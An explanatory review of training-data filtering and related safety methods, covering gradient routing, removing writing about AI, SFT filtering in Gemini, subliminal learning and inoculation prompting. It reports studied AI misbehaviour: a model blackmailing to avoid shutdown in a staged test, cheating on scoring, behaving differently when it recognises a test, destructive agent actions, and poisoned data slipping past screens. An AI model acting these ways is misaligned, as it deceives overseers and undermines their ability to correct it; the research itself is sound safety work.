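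For subjects like these, a developer would need to restore some of the knowledge, either in the prompt or through further training. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and training the missing material back into a second version for trusted users. They argue that this would be reasonably efficient because filtering has most of its effect early in training. In their experiments, a filter that started only after 40% of training was about ten times less effective. This approach would help vaccine researchers more than pupils, who would presumably use the public version.

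### Would this work in much larger models?

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend towards more effective filtering could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a handful of documents it finds with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help in that case, because the model would have to reason at length about the unfamiliar subject, giving software that monitors its written reasoning more to detect.

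Labelling could become a problem too. The researchers got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company building the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data. In their tests, a large token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels became more accurate than the weak one, while document classifiers didn't. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents also worked nearly as well as those trained on labels for each token, so detailed labels may not be essential.

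A more basic limitation is that the classifier detects text *about* medicine, while the developer wants to remove whatever makes a model good at medicine. These mostly overlap, but some text may teach a skill useful in medicine without mentioning medicine, and this kind of filter would let it through.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model

Another approach is to let the model read everything but control where it stores what it learns. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues set aside a small part of a model for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled with that subject, the training program mainly adjusts this part, which the developer deletes after training. The main advantage is that the labels can be incomplete. Once the special part is good at the subject, it also handles related text that nobody labelled, so the rest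 of the model has less to learn from that text. They call this absorption. For example, when they confined only the token for "California" to one dimension of a model's activity, the words most closely aligned with that dimension came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking, in which text labelled as unwanted changes only a set of weights reserved for it. For some of the harmless text, the program switches those weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The researchers used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained with document filtering, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The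 method needed about 5% more computation. Fine-tuning restored the biology after 92 million tokens, the same as with the broader filter, compared with 13 million after an unlearning method.

Routing is most useful when a classifier misses a lot of unwanted text. Roland and colleagues gave a model a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and left half of the training data unlabelled. With the modules removed, the model was about as good at the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation. Document filtering let all the unlabelled text through, so the filtered model was about as good at those subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computation. When every document had a correct label, the two methods performed about equally well.

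The method works best when used from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same kind of masking to a model that had already finished pretraining. After the special part was deleted, the model still answered 68.4% of the WMDP questions correctly, because its original weights held the knowledge. Adding steps to push that knowledge out of those weights worked better. Routing can also target behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using it on models with up to 32 billion weights.

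A removable module could make it easier to serve people who need the knowledge, since a company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine researcher without training a second model. It might also help avoid the blanket refusal, because a developer could teach the model to respond well to different medical questions before removing the medical module. It is unknown whether any of that judgement would survive the removal. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how post-training affects the separation between modules, and it could strengthen or weaken that separation.

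## Removing what the web says about AI

Novels, news reports and research papers about AI often describe systems that deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A language model learns from this text in pretraining, and its developers later tell it that it is an AI. Some researchers worry that it will then behave the way it has learned to expect AIs to behave, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. One remedy is to filter writing about AI out of the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that base models trained on filtered data chose to misbehave less often in test questions. But adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better, and the researchers don't recommend the filter.

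### How stories about AI could shape a model

If a prompt starts with "You are an AI assistant" and describes a chance to escape human control, a base model predicts what an AI would do next, based on the AIs described in its training data. Tice and colleagues call this starting tendency the alignment prior. Post-training is then meant to make the model play one character, a helpful assistant, but it has to start from the characters the model has already learned.

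An invented example shows why adding text might work better than removing it. Suppose the training data contains 100 stories about bad AIs and 20 about good ones, and the model copies the proportions. It would behave badly 100/120, or 83%, of the time. A filter that removes 80 of the bad stories lowers this to 20/40, or 50%. Adding 1,000 good stories and removing nothing lowers it to 100/1,120, or about 9%. Stories about good AIs are rare in ordinary text, so a developer can multiply their number many times, while a filter can at most remove the bad stories that exist. Real models don't copy proportions this neatly, but the example illustrates the difference between the two options.

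The proposal to filter is older than the experiments. In May 2023, Beren Millidge argued in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* that models should know less about how they work and about methods for detecting misaligned AI. Millidge was mostly concerned about what a hostile model could do with this knowledge. In March 2025, Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" and suggested filtering out negative text about AI and giving positive text more weight.

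Sceptics doubt that stories matter much for very capable systems. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so an AI that plans well could work out that it should seek power without having read about it. If they are right, filtering might stop a model from imitating fictional villains but leave the more serious danger in place.

There is some evidence that descriptions of AI alone can change a model. *Consider keeping your threat models private* describes an experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained models on documents that asserted AI systems cheat to get high scores but included no transcripts of an AI cheating. The models then reasoned more about how to earn reward. As the post points out, thinking about reward is less obviously dangerous than cheating.

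In a staged test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model resorted to blackmail to stay online. Anthropic considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged this, and concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible because they had let the model fall back on what it learned in pretraining. The company traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This second conclusion is less secure than the first, because knowing that a model fell back on pretraining doesn't identify which text was to blame. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic's preferred remedy was more training, without deleting stories about evil AI. The company found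 that demonstrations of good behaviour weren't enough and that teaching Claude why misbehaviour is wrong worked better.

### What Tice and colleagues removed and added

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights in the same two stages that O'Brien and colleagues had used for *Deep Ignorance*. The first was pretraining, and the second was midtraining, which uses a smaller amount of mostly higher-quality text. For the unfiltered model, Tice and colleagues continued training a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained.

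Their filter was a blocklist that removed any document containing at least one of 221 terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", with one from a list of mostly negative words, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers wanted to catch all 230 examples of hostile machines and similar beings in a labelled test set while discarding less than 10% of the training data. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web documents and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining text.

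The filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as frightening stories, so it was closer to a filter for the whole subject, although the researchers say it preserved basic knowledge of AI. Its precision was low by design. The list of negative words included "goals", so the filter would probably have removed a report on a robot football match. It also removed a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a free course on networking, apparently because a guest later mentions genocidal conflict between intelligent species.

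The researchers also used several language models to write about 11 billion tokens of artificial documents. Some describe an AI that behaves well when it faces a serious choice, and others describe an AI that behaves badly in a similar situation. The documents take the form of research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data plus the positive documents and another on unfiltered data plus the negative ones. The added documents made up about 1% of each model's training data.

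To score the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' stated values or, secretly, to the AI's own. Every question has one good and one bad answer, and the misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad one. They asked each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they partly tested whether the models had learned more than the scenarios themselves.

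### How often the models chose to misbehave

The table shows the misalignment rates. The last two columns give the rates on the article questions after post-training, first with no description of the model's role and then with a prompt telling it to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, no role | After post-training, told to be harmless |
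|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Negative text throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Negative text in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Positive text throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, with positive text throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31% on the article questions, and by more on the textbook questions. Positive documents lowered it from 45% to 9%. Negative documents raised it to 51% when they appeared throughout training, but had almost no effect on the textbook questions.

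Guessing would give a rate of 50%, so the unfiltered base model did only slightly better than chance. Its score may partly reflect confusion about what to do rather than a settled preference for misbehaving. The filtered model was further from chance, so it wasn't just guessing out of ignorance. Perhaps it had learned from text about people that honest and cautious choices are better, and had seen less text about AI that suggested otherwise.

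The format of the test explains little of the gap. A model that always picks the first answer scores 50% when researchers average over both orders of the answers, and the unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position. But most prompts led the models to pick the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. If the unfiltered model picked it 60% of the time, removing this bias would lower its score only from 44.7% to about 43%.

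A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers trained only one model of each kind, at a cost of about $35,000 each, and their error bars cover only differences between prompts. They also had no comparison model trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed. The filter discarded many documents on science, software, biology and military matters, and losing them could also have affected the answers.

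The timing of the added text also mattered, which the invented example about proportions can't explain. Negative documents added only during midtraining raised the base model's rate of choosing the bad answer to 67%, far more than negative documents added throughout training, even though they contained a tenth as many tokens. Positive text also had its largest effect when it came last. After a billion extra tokens at the end of training, half of them from the positive documents, the base model chose the bad answer less than 1% of the time. Recent text seems to influence a base model strongly, but some of this effect was gone after post-training, when the same model chose the bad answer 15.2% of the time.

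The researchers tried adding public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, had a cheerful and loyal AI companion. This improved the test scores much less than the documents written around the test scenarios did. Too much of a novel may be plot and scenery, as the researchers suggest, but the result also makes it more likely that those documents worked partly by resembling the test questions.

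### After post-training and harmless fine-tuning

Post-training consisted of ordinary conversations and safety examples, followed by preference training. When the prompt gave the models no role, it narrowed the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models from 14 points to 4. The filtered model's rate hardly moved, so the narrowing came from the unfiltered model. With the prompt about being harmless, the gap after post-training was 6 points.

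The filtered model also did worse than the model trained on negative documents throughout. Without a role, the filtered model chose the bad answer 31% of the time, compared with 27% for the model trained on negative documents. The filtered model did worse with all four prompts the researchers tried, and the gap grew to 7 points with the prompt about being harmless. Tice and colleagues suggest that this resembles the 4chan experiment, in which abusive posts made the base model worse but easier to improve. A model trained on a lot of text about AI misbehaviour may have a clearer concept of what post-training teaches it to avoid.

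Relying on this would be risky. The model that read negative documents only in midtraining stayed the worst of those in the table after post-training, at 45%, so bad examples don't help in general. The rate for the model with negative text throughout had also already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading negative documents, and the researchers have no explanation for the drop.

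Their post-training safety examples were also a poor match for the test. Most were about users asking for toxic or dangerous content, while the test questions are about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. This may be why the filtered model didn't improve and the one with positive text got slightly worse. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size that had far more training, scored 15.2% on the same questions without this filter or these documents. A developer with a good post-training process might therefore improve its model more through that process than through filtering.

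Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. In the team's first round of experiments, about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning had returned the unfiltered model to the misalignment rate it had as a base model, while the filtered model kept its gains. That would have been a good argument for filtering, but the larger experiment didn't reproduce it. The larger experiment also differs from Maini and colleagues' finding that training on school mathematics undid most of their safety training, perhaps because Maini's team measured compliance with harmful requests and Tice's team measured choices between two answers.

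### Why the researchers advise against filtering

The filter added little for models trained on the positive documents. In base models, it lowered the rate from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, it made the rate slightly higher with no role and slightly lower with the prompt about being harmless. Tice and colleagues conclude that gains of this size don't justify the work of filtering a huge corpus and the risk of losing useful text.

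They also think ignorance may have held the filtered model back. Their positive documents often show an AI considering a harmful action, seeing why it is tempting and deciding against it. The filtered model had been trained on almost nothing about AIs in such situations. Like the rewritten web pages and moral lessons in *Safety Pretraining*, these documents teach a model about bad behaviour by showing what is wrong with it.

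A personality test showed a small sign of the same problem. In one question, the model had to choose between two decent and two nasty ways for an AI to reply to someone who wants to destroy a rival's business in revenge. The filtered base model chose answers typical of manipulative, narcissistic or callous people more often than the unfiltered one did. Its scores were closer to chance, which the researchers attributed to a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. Post-training removed most of these differences, so the problem was fairly easy to fix on this test.

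The loss to users may be larger. The researchers said online that they didn't expect to recommend filtering text about AI, because a filtered model would probably reason much worse about the subject. Companies hope to use AI to help with alignment research, and a model that knew nothing of earlier attempts would be little help. It would also give poor advice to an official who wanted to know whether a proposed law would reduce the danger, or to anyone trying to judge a frightening headline.

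This loss is plausible but unmeasured. The filtered model matched the unfiltered one on MMLU and averaged one point less over seven general tests, but none of those tests was about AI safety. An easy test would be to ask both models to explain an alignment method or find the flaw in an argument about AI risk. The loss would probably be large if the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, and much smaller if a more accurate filter removed only stories about evil machines.

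*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes a way to keep a capable research assistant. A developer would pretrain the model without the material, test whether it was safe, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close supervision. As with the similar plan for vaccine researchers, the public would still get the version without this fine-tuning. The developer would have to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, since a model that behaved well before it was trained on material about AI risk might behave differently afterwards.

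Tice and colleagues do not rule out narrower filters, such as ones that remove especially harmful examples of AI behaviour. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (November 2026), Cameron Tice, writing as Cam, proposed withholding some details of training and testing from potentially dangerous models, but noted that the case for doing so rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

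### Could filtering make misalignment harder to notice?

Commenters on the experiment raised another worry. When a model learns one bad habit in post-training, such as cheating on programming tasks, it sometimes starts behaving badly in many other ways. One explanation is that the model infers from the cheating that it is playing a villain. The wider misbehavior is alarming, but it also shows developers that something has gone wrong. If pretraining had taught the model that AIs are almost always good, it might keep the one bad habit and behave well everywhere else, so nobody would notice.

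The commenter who made this argument accepted that filtering might still be worthwhile, since a model less inclined to play a villain is also less likely to do something terrible. The worry applies even more to adding positive documents, because they change the model's expectations more than filtering does. But there is some evidence against the worry. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. All four main models, including the filtered one and the one with positive text, became misaligned well outside those subjects. Filtering and positive text therefore gave no reliable protection, but they also didn't stop the misalignment from showing up broadly enough to serve as a warning. The bad advice was quite blatant, however, and a subtler bad habit might not produce the same warning.

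Another commenter thought that a filtered model would misinterpret its own training. The filter removes most of what people have written about whether an AI's actions are acceptable. A model that had never read about cheating for reward might try it less often, but flawed tasks would eventually reward it for cheating anyway, and it would then have less background knowledge to help it recognise the problem and correct itself. The researchers replied that they preferred adding positive text, and hoped that a model could know all about misbehaving AIs while learning to play a character unconnected with them.

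Experiments at Anthropic partly support this reply. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on documents that broke the association between cheating and general wickedness, and this kept the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* proposes building on this with documents about AIs that exploit flawed scoring but are otherwise good. But a model trained this way may keep cheating without showing the wider misbehaviour that would have alerted its developers.

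A deeper objection is that in most stories, an AI that only pretends to be good behaves exactly like a good one, so positive documents don't distinguish the two. One answer is to write documents in which an AI has many chances over a long period to betray people without risk to itself, and never does. A dishonest AI gains nothing by pretending forever, so these stories are at least some evidence that the AI is really good. But they would all still fit an AI that is waiting for a situation nobody would think to write about.

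These arguments assume that a model's behaviour comes mainly from the character it plays. Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise from their training, leans towards this view, but Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with him, notes that cheating for reward may be a partial exception. If models also pick up motives that don't belong to any character, changing what they read about AI characters will do less to prevent those motives.

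### Do the results apply to AI agents?

A model that picks the right answer in a quiz may still do the wrong thing when it works on its own with tools. Tice and colleagues used simple questions because their models were too weak for more realistic tests. The questions also have obvious answers. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A high rate of bad choices on this test is a bad sign, but a low rate shows only that a model can tell which answer its developers want and will select it.

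OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested how far the effect of the added documents extends. Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025, on 340 million tokens of the positive documents and another copy on the same amount of the negative ones. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and other problems, partly through reinforcement learning, and left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect.

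On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. On most of the seven more realistic chat tests, models that had read positive documents and models that had read negative ones scored about the same. Positive documents were better at preventing blackmail, while negative ones raised scores more on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both models did at least as well as the one that had read neither, which suggests that reading about alignment may help regardless of how the AI in the document behaves.

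The agent tests included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, and other tasks that gave it a chance to break rules secretly. On average, the three models' scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI calls these early negative results and says it may have used too little text or added it too late. But its model was closer to a commercial system than the original models were, so these results are the better guide to how the documents would affect an agent. OpenAI didn't test a filtered model. However, filtering had a smaller effect on the quiz than positive documents did, and most of that effect disappeared after fairly simple post-training, so there is little reason to expect filtering to do better on agent tasks.

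*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that standard alignment training made MacDiarmid and colleagues' misaligned model behave safely in chat-like conversations, but that the model still misbehaved when acting as an agent. This is another reason for caution, because a developer who had tested the model only with questions would have thought the problem was solved.

With the newest models, even agent tests are hard to interpret. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation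 awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits found signs in 43% of transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice, although cheema considers Anthropic's wording unclear. If researchers repeated the filtering experiment on a model like these, a lower misalignment rate could mean that the model had better tendencies, or only that it had recognised the questions as a test.

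## Filtering the examples used after pretraining

Developers can also filter the data they use in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, which often come from another model, called the teacher. If the teacher has a bad habit, developers can delete every answer that shows it before training the new model, called the student. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, an informal research update from June 2026, reports that this often works surprisingly badly.

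Examples used after pretraining look easier to filter than pretraining data. There are far fewer of them, so a capable model can read each one in full, and a developer who finds a mistake can redo the fine-tuning without repeating pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter a great deal for the safety of Gemini, Google's family of models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of two Gemini models with versions that were given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Both sets of models scored much the same on tests of misalignment, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating. The researchers don't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

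Developers filter these examples in practice. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes training a model to run on users' own devices, using records of a larger model, Muse Spark, at work. The developers kept records that scored high enough and dropped any that identified the larger model, so that the smaller one wouldn't pick up its identity. A gloomy or manipulative tendency is much harder to find than a model's name, which is easy to search for.

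### Three unwanted traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning. To measure negative emotion, the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To measure confusion about dates, they gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents from 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. A model might doubt this because most of its pretraining text is older. They also counted how often Gemini used blackmail in a contrived test that gave it the opportunity.

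To find out where the traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a model without these traits, and collected several sets of answers to them. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the set that Olmo 3 was trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately. Because the starting model and the prompts stayed the same, differences between the results had to come from the answers or from chance.

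Blackmail and date confusion persisted when the student trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's. Students' scores tended to follow their teachers', although students were less confused about dates and more prone to blackmail. Negative emotion, however, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's and hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

Olmo itself doesn't blackmail, probably because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity. This doesn't explain why Gemini improved after training on Olmo's answers, though. Gemini trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than Gemini trained on other answers, and was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

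### Deleting answers compared with replacing them

The researchers then looked for small groups of prompts that might be responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 prompts for which either model's answer involved role-play. They tried four ways of treating each group.

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Did the student show the trait? |
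|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to the 734 date prompts removed the date confusion, even though the other 9,266 answers were still Gemini's. Deleting the same 734 prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail when the researchers replaced the answers to the role-play prompts or deleted those prompts. In the date test, they deleted every prompt that led to a mention of a date, whether or not the answer showed confusion, so a careless filter can't explain why deletion had so little effect.

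Replacing an answer gives the student an example of what to do, while deleting it leaves the student to infer this from the rest of the teacher's output. Wu made the same objection to filtering pretraining data. The result also fits the experiments with rewritten web pages and with stories about well-behaved AI, in which adding good examples worked better than only removing bad ones. A developer who knows which prompts bring out a habit should therefore get new answers to those prompts from a teacher that lacks the habit, though that teacher may have other bad habits.

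Blackmail was harder to trace to particular prompts than date confusion was. Almost every group of prompts the researchers tried affected it, including a group of 89 that Gemini or Olmo had refused. Using Gemini's answers to just those 89, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate of a student otherwise trained on Olmo's answers. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, but it isn't obvious how a handful of refusals would teach role-play. The blackmail results were also noisy, so this experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on it much.

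### Why did deletion fail?

The same pretrained model lost both blackmail and date confusion when it was fine-tuned on Olmo's answers. For those two traits, this rules out the most pessimistic of the seven explanations Google DeepMind considered, which is that pretraining fixes the trait and no fine-tuning data could remove it.

The same prompts produced the traits with one set of answers and not with another, which is evidence against two explanations based on the prompts. One is that some prompts make a model generalise strangely whatever the answers are. The other is that the prompts never cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Both explanations are still open for negative emotion. Pretraining also seems to play a part there, since Olmo showed much less emotion than Gemini after training on the same data.

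Another possibility is that fine-tuning teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it then takes on everything its pretraining text associated with Gemini. In the simplest version of this account, the three traits should appear and disappear together, but they didn't.

Two explanations remain fairly plausible. The remaining answers may express the trait too mildly for a filter to detect, such as through a slightly cautious remark about a recent event. Or the student may infer from thousands of ordinary answers what kind of assistant would have written them, and that such an assistant would also doubt the date. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose roughly in line with Gemini's share. They call this mild evidence for the second explanation, but mild examples spread evenly through the data would produce the same pattern. Training the student only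 on Gemini's answers to mathematics problems could help distinguish the two explanations, because those answers would rarely express even mild doubts about the date.

The last explanation is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from teacher to student through data that have nothing to do with it.

### A preference for wolves in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without mentioning wolves. They tested the student with 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal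 and similar things, asking each 100 times. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before the training and in up to 50.4% afterwards when the training and the test both used Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. When both used an instruction telling the model that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. Its outputs on some prompt then differ by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output depends on each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's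 change, multiply the two:

Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the student never starts by moving away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the same starting weights, the calculation doesn't prove that the student will pick up the teacher's love of wolves.

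In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, much as steering does, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction. Cancelling this shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect on the student. The student also didn't pick up a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, which steering couldn't make the original model prefer either.

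### When subliminal learning disappears

The effect is easy to lose. When Nief and colleagues trained the student with Qwen's standard opening instruction but tested it without that instruction, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also depended on using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

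Later work suggests that these limits are not universal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect does survive training all the weights, at least in Pythia-160M, a very small model. They also measured how much a shared starting point matters, counting a training run as showing transfer if the student favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did.

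| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Runs showing transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Subliminal learning can therefore occur between models with different starting weights, but the effect is usually tiny. This slightly weakens Google DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning in Gemini, which was that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. Subliminal learning is still unlikely to be the main cause, because the traits passed between the two models quite strongly.

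Studies also disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. The random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of small models. So a slight preference for some numbers over others can be enough to pass on the trait.

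Skills can pass to the student this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday requests. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 points better at counting letters, and a variant of the method raised the student's accuracy to 59.8%. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, made no useful gain, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its comparison model.

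### Would a more careful reader catch the trait?

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with a teacher that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting data. The researchers first removed records of the teacher's work that contained suspicious keywords. They then had a language model read the remaining 1,200, and it found only one to remove, although it had caught all five destructive examples in a small trial. The students' average rate of destructive behaviour still rose from 35.5% to 41.8%, but the rise means little because the rates varied so much between training runs.

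Rewriting the examples may not help either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which a teacher model's sentiment toward a subject passed to models from other families through ordinary instructions and answers, even after researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. Ordinary text can carry more meaning than a list of numbers, which may be why the transfer depended less on the models sharing a starting point.

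Two papers from late 2026 give further reasons not to rely on screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can become harmful once a developer mixes in clean data, so checking each dataset separately may miss the danger.

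When a filter for weapons-related biology leaves dangerous knowledge in the data, it has usually missed a document that an expert would recognise, or several harmless-looking ones that together contain the necessary facts. A better classifier could catch at least some of these. But a developer who doesn't want a student to love wolves could read all 10,000 lists of numbers and find nothing to delete. The developer would also find nothing to delete if a teacher's mild prejudice against some group passed to the student through answers about cookery and spreadsheets. Choosing a different teacher would help more than rereading the answers, and the developer would have to test the finished student as well as its data.

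### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The developer leaves out the instruction when people use the model. The instruction resembles the warning tags that Maini and colleagues put in pretraining text, but it is in plain language and the developer doesn't have to mark which examples are bad.

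In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the technique with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. A model trained on them normally learns both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals, though this training included no such answers.

Their explanation is that a model learns less from what it already expects. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss, −log *p*, falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, so training does little to adjust the weights towards speaking Spanish. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

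Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, the spread of one bad habit into general misbehaviour. They used three sets of examples: insecure computer code, answers that cheat the scoring method, and strange tastes in art and music. In all three, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general misbehaviour. The models kept their narrow habits, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote it. Tan and colleagues also found early signs that inoculation can reduce subliminal learning. That would be an advantage over filtering, because a developer can describe a teacher's trait even when no single example shows it.

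Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same idea independently and focused more on whether the model still learned something useful. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on programming answers that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the model cheated less afterwards and wrote more correct programs than after ordinary training on the same answers. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before fine-tuning, although every training example was a cheat. The method also reduced flattery of users who were wrong, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and abuse learned from Reddit replies.

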